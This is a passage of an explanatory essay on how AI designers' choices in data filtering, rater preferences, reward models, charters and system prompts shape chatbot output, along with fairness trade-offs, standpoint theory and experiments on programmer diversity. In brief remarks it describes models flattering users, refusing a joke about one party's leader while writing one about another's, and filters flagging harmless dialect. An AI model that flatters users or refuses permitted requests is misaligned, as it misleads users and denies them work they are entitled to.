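# How the People Who Design AI Systems Shape What Those Systems Say: Data Collection, Bias Mitigation and Disclosure

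## How a designer's choice reaches a model's output

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The predictions draw on patterns in a vast body of text that people choose. People also decide which answers count as good, what the model should refuse to do and which tests it must pass before release. Here, "designer" means anyone whose decisions shape the system, including researchers, engineers, managers, policy staff and those who commission data.

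The reasons behind these decisions are harder to identify. Two teams may filter text differently because their members grew up in different countries, because one team happened to pick a stricter setting, or because one team is following a client's requirements. To tell these explanations apart, one first has to know which steps in building a model involve human decisions.

### From web page to chatbot

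Few developers describe every stage of their work. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) does so for a model of the same name, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss institutions built and released with its data and code. With this account, we can follow a single sentence through the process. Suppose someone posts an inoffensive joke on a web forum in African American English, which some linguists call African American Language: "My alarm clock be calling me every morning, and I ain't never called it back." The "be", which marks a habitual action, and the double negative both follow the dialect's regular grammar.

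Developers first collect text, mostly starting from crawls, which are bulk copies of web pages. Some site owners closed their sites to AI crawlers only after a crawl had copied the pages. The Apertus team applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to everything gathered since 2013, which removed an estimated 8% of its English text and 4% of its text in other languages. A decision like this changes what a model learns about. If the forum has opted out, the joke is left out of the training data along with everything else on the site. Dialect is scarce to begin with. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for African American English and found it in as little as 0.007% of documents.

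The next step is the data filter, a rule or classifier that determines which documents stay in the training data. The Apertus team trained a toxicity classifier on texts scored for five kinds of harm, including racial bias and violence, and counted any score above zero as toxic. In each of nine languages, the team then removed the 5% of documents that the classifier rated most toxic, exempting collections already limited to educational pages. Someone had to choose that 5%, and because the share is fixed, a language with unusually civil web pages loses the same share of documents as one full of abuse.

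A second type of filter selects for quality, and it would probably remove the alarm-clock joke even if nobody found it offensive. Early in training, much of Apertus's English came from the roughly one-third of web pages that a classifier scored as most educational. Deas and colleagues found African American English in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of such pages that Apertus used. Most of the 16 filters they tested were also more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English. The choice of quality filter affects which registers and subjects a model can handle well. Strict filtering is not always technically necessary. Mohri (2026) ran experiments with plentiful computing power and scarce text, and concluded in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that using no filter is best when there is enough computing power.

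During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the remaining text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. For Apertus, this cycle repeated over 15 trillion tokens. The designers choose the mixture of text, which affects the languages and skills the model ends up with. The Apertus team used about 40% non-English text and raised the share of mathematics and code as training went on. It chose between mixtures by training small models and comparing their scores on standard tests, so the content of the tests influenced the text used to train the large model.

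One joke left among 15 trillion training tokens makes no measurable difference to a model's output. The amount of similar text left with it does matter, but the effect is hard to predict. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports that its researchers expected language models to handle African American English poorly, partly because training text contains so little of it, but they found that the systems generally did not mock Black Americans or produce inauthentic dialect.

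At this point the model can continue a passage but is poor at conversation, so developers gather ratings from raters, or annotators, people they pay or recruit to label data or judge a model's answers. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices as preference data and often use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers as the raters might have. The designers decide whom to ask and what instructions to give. A rater who does not speak the dialect may read "ain't never" as crude, mark the alarm-clock joke as toxic and prefer a blander one.

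Reward models show signs of this, though the evidence is uneven. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on the same material in mainstream English and in a rule-based translation into African American English. Every model agreed with the recorded preferences less often in the dialect version, by 4 percentage points on average, and every model scored the translated answers lower. But on pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the dialect version and two favoured neither. Part of the penalty may therefore be for awkward machine translation rather than for dialect. The test on human-written texts also has a weakness, because the models scored those texts without a prompt that they might be answering.

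Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or judgements. The Apertus team began with roughly four million examples of requests and good responses, including 46,170 in or about Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, and 6,179 in Swiss German dialects. The choice of examples affects which languages a model replies in, its tone and how readily it refuses requests. The team deleted examples that mentioned OpenAI or Anthropic so that the model would not misstate who had made it.

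After training the model on examples, the team trained it on scores. For each request, they sampled ten answers from their own model and ranked any further answer against them. An answer that scored at least as well as two of the ten received 0.2, and one that matched or beat all ten received 1. Training then made answers near the top of the ranking more probable and those near the bottom less so. If jokes in dialect keep ranking near the bottom, the model will drift towards mainstream English, and if refusals outscore them, it may decline to write such jokes at all. The scores for ordinary requests came from a ready-made reward model that its makers had trained on 26 million preference pairs, so Apertus inherited the preferences of raters whom its own designers had not recruited.

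For contested subjects, the team used a set of written principles, the Swiss AI Charter, whose 11 articles set out how its model should behave. Other developers call such a document a constitution or a model specification. A separate language model, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, used the charter to grade answers from 1 to 9 for compliance. The designers' choice here is the charter's wording. One clause favours steady steps over abrupt or radical shifts, which could make answers about political reform more cautious. Two others are about respecting linguistic diversity and not reinforcing stereotypes, so a grader could mark the dialect joke up under the first or down under the second. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those who took a side agreed with the articles, but agreement with such broad wording does not settle which clause should take priority when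 two conflict.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. Apertus's recommended prompt summarises the charter and asks for Swiss High German spelling, without the letter ß. Adding one line that requires standard English would be enough to remove the dialect from the alarm-clock joke, however fluent the underlying model is in that dialect. Designers can also change this layer fastest. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Bias to Positionality* that training text changes slowly, tuning changes somewhat faster, and a system prompt can change in response to events.

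The last step is testing before release, when designers decide which failures should hold the model back. The Apertus team found that its model was more likely to confirm false medical claims in languages with little training text. It released the model anyway, partly because competing open models did much worse. Testing tools also introduce errors. The team had the model translate a joking Portuguese exchange in which one person threatens to "break" another, who laughs and says "let's go". OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged the Portuguese, but its violence score rose by 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale once the English translation appeared.

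Toxicity filters, charters and moderation tools are mitigations, steps to reduce a harm or bias, such as removing data or rewriting a user's request. Mitigations can themselves be biased against a dialect, and an audit, a structured test of a system's outputs that outsiders usually carry out, can locate the fault. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited the safety filters of image generators in five non-standard varieties of English. One filter flagged harmless requests in African American English as toxic, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful ones. Dialect had little effect on the part of the system that draws the pictures, so the fault lay with the text filters.

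### Three sources of bias

Concern about designers' influence dates to at least the 1990s, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who studied the ethics of computing, classified bias in computer systems by its source. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok et al., 1996) restates their scheme and defines a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. This definition excludes random faults and regular errors that harm nobody unfairly.

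Pre-existing bias comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system. In a 1987 experiment by Huff and Cooper, for example, designers unknowingly wrote software that suited males better than females. Technical bias comes from how engineers solve a design problem. Punch-card voting machines with long written directions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots, regardless of the engineers' attitudes toward them. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their values differ from those the designers had in mind. American learning games that reward competition, for instance, put pupils from more cooperative cultures at a disadvantage.

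All three kinds of bias could affect the alarm-clock joke. A rater's disdain for the dialect is pre-existing bias. A cut-off that removes a fixed 5% of documents may produce technical bias, and a filter built for one community's English may produce emergent bias when another community starts to use the product. But these categories do not show who is responsible. Friedman and colleagues count the prejudices of society, organisations and individual designers or clients as pre-existing bias, so bias from an engineer's upbringing and bias from an employer's orders fall into the same category.

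### Three claims and what would support them

Any account of designers' influence has to distinguish three kinds of effect. An *effect of background* is a difference in outputs that comes from the gender, country, politics or training of the designers or raters. An *effect of choice* comes from a design decision, whoever makes it. An *effect of organisation* comes from the demands that an employer, client, market or government places on designers.

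To show an effect of background, an experimenter would give people from different backgrounds the same task, instructions and tools, and compare the resulting systems. For example, speakers and non-speakers of the dialect could rate the same thousand pairs of jokes, and engineers could fine-tune two copies of one model, each on one group's ratings. The two copies would have to behave differently, because disagreement between the groups can disappear when a developer pools their votes. Researchers who study such influences use the term positionality for the social and intellectual position from which a person, or by extension a dataset or model, judges things. Murray-Rust and colleagues caution that the position of a model's creators, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results can all differ.

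Researchers can isolate the effect of a design choice by changing one decision while keeping the team the same, so that the team's membership cannot explain any difference in the results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned the same early version of Apertus with and without data under restrictive licences. Removing that data lowered the score on one strict version of a general-knowledge exam from 0.513 to 0.253 and raised the score on a test of common misconceptions from 0.486 to 0.518.

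The team's reasons for keeping the licence filter despite the lower exam score are a separate question. Its report cites compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which suggests that the organisation influenced the choice, but it also presents the filter as part of responsible development, which could reflect the designers' own convictions. The evidence for organisational influence would be stronger if dated records showed a new demand from an employer or regulator, then a changed setting, then changed outputs, while the team's members stayed the same. The licence filter also shows that the claims can be compatible. A choice explains how the output changed, while background and organisation are competing or joint explanations of why somebody made that choice.

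Comparing two finished models cannot separate these explanations. Suppose a model from one country writes the alarm-clock joke and a model from another refuses. The same contrast would appear whether the companies had hired different raters, set different filter thresholds or answered to different governments. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found that the assessments varied with the region where a model was made. Although the title suggests a cause, they did not try to identify one, because most of the developers had disclosed too little about their design process.

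Even the developer's nationality can be an unreliable guide to what shaped a model's output. Apertus is Swiss, but many of the answers in its preference training came from Llama and Qwen, models made by the American company Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers also used Qwen to grade answers against the Swiss charter. Tracing an output to its source requires access to the intermediate stages of a model's development. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose developers released the data and saved versions from every stage, a sequence they call the "model flow". With such material, outsiders can change one step, run it again and measure the effect of that choice. To measure the effect of the designers' background or organisation, they would also need to know who made the decision and on whose orders.

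## Arguments about whether a neutral system is possible

One could ask designers to make these choices neutrally. Critics argue that calling a system neutral or biased requires picking a standard to compare it with, and that picking one is itself a value judgement.

### Biased relative to what?

In a country where nine in ten nurses are women, a language model might write a hundred short stories about local nurses, ninety of them about women. The stories show no bias compared with the actual workforce, but they are heavily skewed compared with an equal split between men and women. Someone who worries that boys seldom read about male nurses might want more of the stories to be about men than women. Counting the characters more carefully will not settle which of these standards is right.

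Murray-Rust and colleagues define bias as deviation from a standard and point out that people who use the word often don't say which standard they mean. A statistician can call the gap between an estimate and the true value "bias" without blaming anyone. In arguments about AI, the word is usually an accusation, so the choice of standard also determines whether somebody has done wrong.

Researchers have often been vague about what they mean by "bias". *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the label "racial bias" applied to three different behaviours: associating names common among African Americans with unpleasant words, scoring the emotion in a sentence differently when it contains such a name, and rating tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first two concern people mentioned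 in a text and the third concerns people who write, so a remedy for one behaviour may do nothing for the others.

About a third of the papers Blodgett and colleagues reviewed gave no apparent ethical reason for concern about bias, and many of these treated it as a problem of system performance. Even when papers gave clear reasons, their methods often didn't match them. Thirty papers cited the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. This is still a value judgement, but stating it allows other people to dispute it.

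### A choice that arithmetic forces

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, usually cannot meet every reasonable standard at once, and there is a short proof of this.

Take a moderation filter that checks 1,000 posts from each of two forums. On forum A, 500 of the posts are abusive, and on forum B, 200 are. These shares, 0.5 and 0.2, are the base rates, written *p*. The designers might want the filter to perform equally well on both forums in three respects:

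- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged posts that really are abusive
- the false negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, the share of abusive posts that the filter leaves up
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless posts that it flags

In a forum with N posts, pN are abusive, and the filter catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of harmless posts, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

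FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the two forums have the same PPV and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The false positive rates must then differ whenever the base rates differ, unless every flag is correct. The numbers below use a PPV of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both forums.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 500 | 200 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 400 | 160 |
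| Abusive posts missed | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless posts | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless post is four times as likely to be removed from forum A as from forum B. The designers could cut forum A's false positive rate to 5% by flagging fewer posts there. But to keep four in five flags correct, the filter would then catch only 100 of the 500 abusive posts, leaving up 300 that it used to remove. The designers could instead let forum B's rate rise to 20% and keep catching the same amount of abuse. The filter would then flag 160 harmless posts there instead of 40, and half of its flags on that forum would be wrong. The choice of which error to equalise therefore determines whether the designers put first harmless posters on forum A, the targets of abuse there, or harmless posters on forum B.

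This algebra comes from a dispute about criminal justice. Reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Some critics had complained that ProPublica set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but the imbalance remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

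Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: a score should mean the same thing in each group (30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance of having the predicted trait), the average score of people who have the trait should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the filter with moderators would not avoid the trade-off.

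Designers can still reduce the harm by raising the filter's PPV. If it rose to 0.95 and the miss rate stayed the same, the false positive rates would fall to about 4% and 1%. The proof assumes that we know which posts are abusive. If the people who labelled the posts mistook forum A's dialect for rudeness, part of the difference in base rates comes from their error. The result applies only to systems that sort cases, such as the filters that select a chatbot's training text and screen its answers. It does not apply to a chatbot's essay on taxation, which has no false positive rate.

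### Objectivity without neutrality

Feminist critics of science challenged neutrality long before chatbots. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) criticised what she called the "god trick" of presenting knowledge as though nobody in particular had produced it. She compared knowing to seeing. A dog's eye, an insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera all pick out different features of the world, and none delivers an unprocessed picture. Human observers also see from a particular position, and Haraway concluded that they become more objective by acknowledging that position and answering for it.

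Haraway rejected relativism, the position that every view is equally good. She considered it another version of the god trick, because a person who treats all positions as equal also avoids taking responsibility for one. She proposed instead that people with different partial views combine and criticise them.

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explained why ordinary scientific checks may fail to catch a shared assumption. When several teams repeat an experiment, values that differ between the teams tend to show up as differences in their results, but a belief they all hold does not. Harding therefore called for "strong objectivity", which means examining researchers and their assumptions as critically as the things they study.

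Her method belongs to standpoint theory, which holds that the lives of marginalised people are good places to start asking questions about a society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* notes that its advocates drew especially on women's experience of caring work. In one of Harding's examples, taken from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, men who leave cleaning and childcare to women come to see these tasks as part of nature rather than as labour. A researcher who starts from the women's daily lives will ask why one group does this work and how the economy depends on it.

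The same problem can arise when people label data for a toxicity filter. Developers often check labels by measuring how much the raters agree. If none of the raters speaks the dialect used in the alarm-clock joke, they may all mark the joke as toxic, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Asking them to be more neutral would not help, because they already think they are neutral. Harding (1995) went further in *Strong objectivity*, arguing that the ideal of neutrality can be an obstacle to objectivity when distorting values have shaped a project from the start.

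### Applying positionality to models

*Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo and Gergle, 2022) extended these ideas from researchers to models. Working with classifiers for toxic comments, Cambo and Gergle developed a way to compare the positions of data scientists, raters and finished models by the labels each gives to samples of comments. The comparison can show whose judgements a classifier resembles, but not why.

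Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish between creators' position, intended behaviour and enacted behaviour (what the model does in use). For language models, they turn this distinction into a matrix with six layers, from the world's texts to the conversation with a user. The table below simplifies four of them.

| Layer | Creators' position | Intended behaviour | Enacted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
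| Training text | People who run crawls and write filters | Rules about what to include | Leanings and gaps that follow from the text |
| Fine-tuning | Raters and safety teams | Preference data and written principles | Trade-offs between values, or flattery of users |
| System prompt | Product teams and clients | Instructions on identity, values and style | Older habits that persist under a new persona |
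| Conversation | The user's purpose and skill | The role or stance the user requests | Role-play, persuasion or drift |

Because the columns need not match, it may be a mistake to infer a team's attitudes from the harmless posts its filter removes, or the filter's effects from the team's good intentions. Public information is also uneven across the columns. Murray-Rust and colleagues found statements of intention at every layer, many of them claims of neutrality. Statements about creators mostly concern people with little power, such as raters and users, and outsiders supply most accounts of enacted behaviour. To fill part of this gap, some people have proposed that developers publish positionality statements describing their own assumptions and politics. The matrix organises evidence but cannot measure how much a creator's position contributes to an output.

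Murray-Rust and colleagues defend applying the term "standpoint" to a model because users often respond to a chatbot as though someone were speaking, and trust it more than they should. One might object that a computer program has no standpoint because it has no life. The researchers agree that a model has no lived experience and cannot be held to account as a human speaker can. But one can ask where its answers come from without believing it has a self.

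### Outside standards and the origins of a view

Some of the standards designers work to come from outside, such as from laws, benchmarks or facts. If a law forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race, an auditor can swap the names on otherwise identical CVs and see whether a hiring program changes its scores. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that "bias" describes such cases well, where a law or benchmark supplies the comparison. Facts can also supply one. Harding insists that the earth is not equally flat and round, and Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that a model may look politically biased because it rejects a falsehood.

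These standards narrow the choice but don't remove it. Chouldechova notes that the law may require equal selection rates in employment or admissions, but finds that criterion hard to justify for predicting crime. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute could have agreed about who had reoffended and still disagreed about whether the score was fair. Accuracy also leaves room to choose which facts to include. One answer about immigration could list only its drawbacks and another only its benefits, and every sentence in both could be true.

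A system can still be neutral in a limited sense, by treating named groups alike on a stated measure. A developer could try to extend this to politics by checking whether a model's answers to mirror-image requests from the left and the right show equal care. This can catch faults such as a model writing a joke about one party's leader but refusing to write one about the other's. But someone has to decide which requests mirror each other, and whether two claims deserve equal treatment when one has far more evidence.

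A different objection is that the origin of a view does not show that it is wrong. Ten engineers from one city might write a rule about medical advice that doctors everywhere would endorse. Philosophers of science have traditionally separated the context of discovery, where someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, where others test it, and have held that scientific method governs only the testing. Harding replies that researchers can test only hypotheses that somebody has formulated, in the terms that person chose. If a team defines toxic text as text with swear words, its tests will show how well the classifier finds swear words, but not whether the definition is good.

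Harding writes that the questions come from marginalised lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the conduct of people who make policy. She does not claim that a marginal position makes a person right, and Haraway likewise warns against romanticising the views of the less powerful. People can also reason from a group's situation without belonging to it, as Hegel did when he analysed the relation between master and slave without having been a slave. A team whose members all come from similar backgrounds therefore has reason to check its assumptions with others, but its composition alone is not evidence of a mistake.

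Standpoint theory has a harder problem defending its claim that some starting points produce less distorted accounts than others. Comparing these accounts seems to require a measure that does not depend on any starting point. Harding defends the claim by arguing that feminist research found sexist errors in biology and the social sciences that supposedly value-free research had missed. That is a good reason to try the method on language models, but it does not show that the method will work there.

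### A view from everywhere

Neuman suggests that language models might offer a kind of impartiality that no person can. The philosopher John Rawls asked readers to imagine choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents, so that nobody could favour themselves, but real people cannot forget who they are. Neuman argues that a language model has no class or childhood and loses nothing when taxes rise, yet its training text contains the arguments of rich and poor, colonisers and colonised. A model might therefore approach fairness by combining many people's perspectives instead of setting identities aside, as Rawls proposed.

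Neuman has serious reservations about this idea. Wealthy, literate people write and preserve more text than others, English has a privileged place in many collections, and outsiders often wrote the descriptions of marginalised groups. A model that sounds impartial might be applying a fair principle, but it might also be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the norms of educated institutions, or producing the inclusive language that raters rewarded.

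Neuman proposes telling these apart by asking models to divide resources among invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and then repeating the questions with familiar groups in the same circumstances. A model that changes its decision is responding to the names. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning would help show at what stage this response appears. Neuman presents these tests as a research programme and reports no results.

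Even a perfectly impartial chooser, who does not know which person they will be, needs a principle for deciding between policies. One policy might give nine people out of ten a welfare score of 10 and the last person a score of 1, while another gives everyone 8. The economist John Harsanyi showed that a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone, who wants the best expected result, will pick the policy with the higher average, which is the first, at 9.1. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off and would favour the second.

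Murray-Rust and colleagues object that the supposed everywhere has passed through one company's selection of text, one pool of raters and one set of instructions. They call it "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports some supporting evidence from a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. That finding counts against the models in the study, and better data might narrow the gap. But anyone rebalancing the data must decide whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and Neuman concedes that this question has no neutral answer.

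### Several openly partial systems

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the search for a single impartial viewpoint. She argues that every political settlement excludes somebody, and that calling it rational or neutral hides the exclusion. She wants democracies to let opponents fight as adversaries who accept each other's right to compete, without expecting them to agree. Her theory is about politics in general, but applied to language models it favours a choice of openly partial systems, like newspapers with known leanings, over one that its maker presents as neutral.

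Murray-Rust and colleagues similarly recommend preserving disagreement instead of averaging it away. They cite Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, for which the Māori-speaking community governs the training text, and European projects that present their data as a European alternative. Buyl and colleagues found that models from different regions already assess political figures differently, but this variety helps users little if the makers do not disclose it.

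Plurality also has problems. Users may pick whichever system agrees with them, and few organisations can afford to train a large model. A declared position is useful only if the model's behaviour matches it. Some decisions cannot be plural, because a forum that removes a post removes it for everyone, whichever type of error its designers chose to equalise. Plurality also requires deciding which positions to admit. Neuman asks whether hateful or authoritarian views should have equal influence. Mouffe would admit only opponents who accept liberty and equality for all, however much they disagree about what those words require, but that condition is itself a political standard.

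## Experiments that change who builds a system or writes its principles

Harding's argument gives a team of similar people a reason to look for outside views, but the team can't use it to estimate how much new members would change the finished system. Experiments that measure this are rare, and the main one on programmers' backgrounds did not involve a language model.

### One assignment for about 400 engineers

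Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked whether biased predictions come from the people who write a program or from the data they work with. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths scores from biographical details like those on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 people outside the training data. The records came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check the predictions against real test results. The task resembles automated hiring, in which an employer uses application forms to predict how well people will perform.

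The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None | Baseline |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical note that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they were less erratic, not because they were less biased |
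| Guidance | Biased | The same note and a plain-language paper on correcting unrepresentative samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it and wrote worse programs than the reminder group |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in the plan they registered under a similar title, described the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" whose members fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. If women with high scores are mostly missing from the examples, for instance, a program will learn to predict low scores for women. The researchers judged every program on a representative population, so an engineer who noticed and corrected for the gap would do better.

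The researchers also varied the rewards. For the students among the engineers, the program was graded homework. Each student was randomly assigned one of two accuracy thresholds for passing and one of two amounts of extra credit for the same improvement. For hired programmers, the researchers planned a competition with prizes and bonuses for accuracy.

To measure bias, the researchers included pairs of test records that were identical except for gender. If a program predicted 260 for the man and 250 for the woman, the ten-point difference could come only from how it used gender. They also compared predictions with real scores, because a program can ignore gender and still underestimate women through other details on the form, such as their occupation.

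### Results for data, effort and background

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came through greater effort. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the rewards, apparently because an extra hour of work achieved more. Bonuses for accuracy may therefore have little effect if the data are poor.

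The finding that most of the bias came from the data depends on how badly the researchers distorted that data. With a milder distortion, the programmers' share of the bias could have been larger. The researchers also chose the data themselves, whereas in a company, engineers or their managers often make that choice, and their backgrounds might influence it.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. Engineers who showed little bias on an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words about men and women with words about careers and family, did not write less biased programs either. Individually, the engineers wrote programs that were about equally biased. VentureBeat first reported that the study showed white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its headline and text.

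A small difference could have gone unnoticed. Each engineer made 20,000 predictions and the total was 8.2 million, which implies about 410 engineers. Women made up 29%, or about 30 in each of the four groups. About 5% were Black or Latino, or roughly five per group, so only a very large difference between them and the other engineers would have shown up.

The engineers also had little experience. Around 80% came from a university machine-learning bootcamp, where participants had an average of 1.2 years of work experience, although 31% had already been software engineers at a well-known company. The rest were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, because the researchers describe 60 freelancers as 20% of the sample, but 60 is about 15% of 410. Either way, the study had fewer professionals than planned, as the registered design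 called for 464 programmers, 200 of them hired.

The result for technical guidance also needs care because the researchers randomized who received the paper, not who understood it. Engineers who understood it may already have been better programmers, so their lower bias does not show how much the paper would help the others if someone explained it well.

### Why shared errors matter

Prediction errors were, however, correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, and two men were especially likely to misjudge the same people in the same direction. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, even though the women's programs were no better on their own.

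The reason is a property of averages. Suppose two programs are right on average but miss individual scores. Each has error variance *v*, the average of its squared misses, and their errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ have correlation *r*. A correlation of 1 means that they make the same errors, and 0 means that one program's errors tell us nothing about the other's. The variance of the averaged prediction is

Var((*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2) = (*v* + *v* + 2*rv*)/4 = *v*(1 + *r*)/2

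If each person's errors have variance *v* and two men's errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their predictions reduces the variance to 0.9*v*. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 reduces it to 0.7*v*. These correlations are illustrative, not measured in the experiment, but they show why a group's make-up can matter even when its members are equally accurate.

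Adding more people of the same kind is a poor substitute for a mixed pair. For *n* programs with the same correlation *r* between every two, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which never falls below *rv*. With ten men whose errors correlate at 0.8, the variance would be 0.82*v*, still higher than the mixed pair's.

However, averaging does not remove an error that the programs share. If both programs place women ten points too low on average, the combined prediction will too. The mixed pair is more accurate about individuals, but not necessarily fairer to women as a group. This shows an effect of background on accuracy, but gives little support to the more common claim that diverse teams write less prejudiced software.

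### From lone engineers to teams

The pairs in this calculation never worked together, because Cowgill and colleagues combined the predictions of people who had each written a program alone. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, argue that the experiment therefore provides little evidence about the diversity of teams. They distinguish two ways diversity might help. People with different lives may know different things, such as how a program is likely to fail for someone like them. A mixed group may also discuss a problem more thoroughly, with less pressure to conform and more sharing of information, but engineers who work alone cannot benefit from this.

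The design also gave engineers little opportunity to apply different knowledge. The researchers had decided what to predict, which personal details to use and how to score the result. They obscured the variable names, so engineers could not use their experience to recognise why a variable might be misleading for women. They scored predictions by mean squared error, which penalises a ten-point miss equally whether it hurts a man or a woman.

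Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect diversity to matter more when a team defines the problem. They cite a healthcare program that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. Because Black patients had less access to care, their past care had cost less, and the program underestimated their needs. Someone familiar with this unequal access might have objected to using cost. An engineer given cost as a fixed target could have predicted it perfectly and left the bias in place.

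They also concede that the experiment resembles many real jobs, in which engineers receive a problem that others have defined. Given the null result, a company that hires a more varied group of programmers but lets the same few managers choose the data and the target should not expect much change in its products.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, and Cowgill's CV (2026) lists the study as a 2020 conference paper. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, ran a smaller experiment that included discussion and focused on the stage where a team decides what to build. They randomly paired 54 software students and gave each pair 24 proposed features for an AI system that approves loans. Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. One risky feature would have flagged applicants from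 low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Each pair talked for about an hour and rated every feature from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority).

Afterwards the researchers compared 13 diverse pairs, which had at least one LGBTQIA+ member, with 14 pairs in which both members were heterosexual. The diverse pairs firmly rejected more of the risky features (5.23 on average, against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones (1.69, against 2.21). In total, the diverse pairs averaged 6.92 fair decisions out of a possible 16, and the others averaged 6.50. Over all 13 diverse pairs, that is a difference of between five and six decisions.

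This is weak support for the paper's title. The researchers did no significance tests because the sample was too small. They also chose to compare the pairs by sexual orientation only after collecting the students' demographic details and finding that it split the pairs into groups of similar size. Other differences between the groups, such as gender or work experience, could explain the result. The written reasons do fit the researchers' interpretation, since diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and the others wrote more about profit and project goals. But nobody built the loan system, so the study cannot show whether the ratings would have changed its decisions.

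Many practitioners believe that team composition matters. Those quoted in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) treat a homogeneous team as a warning sign, and the interviews in *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) reflect a similar view. A better experiment would randomly assign professionals to mixed or homogeneous teams, let each team choose the data and the target, and compare the resulting systems.

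### Principles from a sample of the public

An experimenter can change who writes a language model's principles without changing who builds it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to train a model on principles from the public. The paper compares this model with one trained on the constitution that Anthropic was then using for its model Claude.

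The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance it by race because the survey company's tools did not cover race. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

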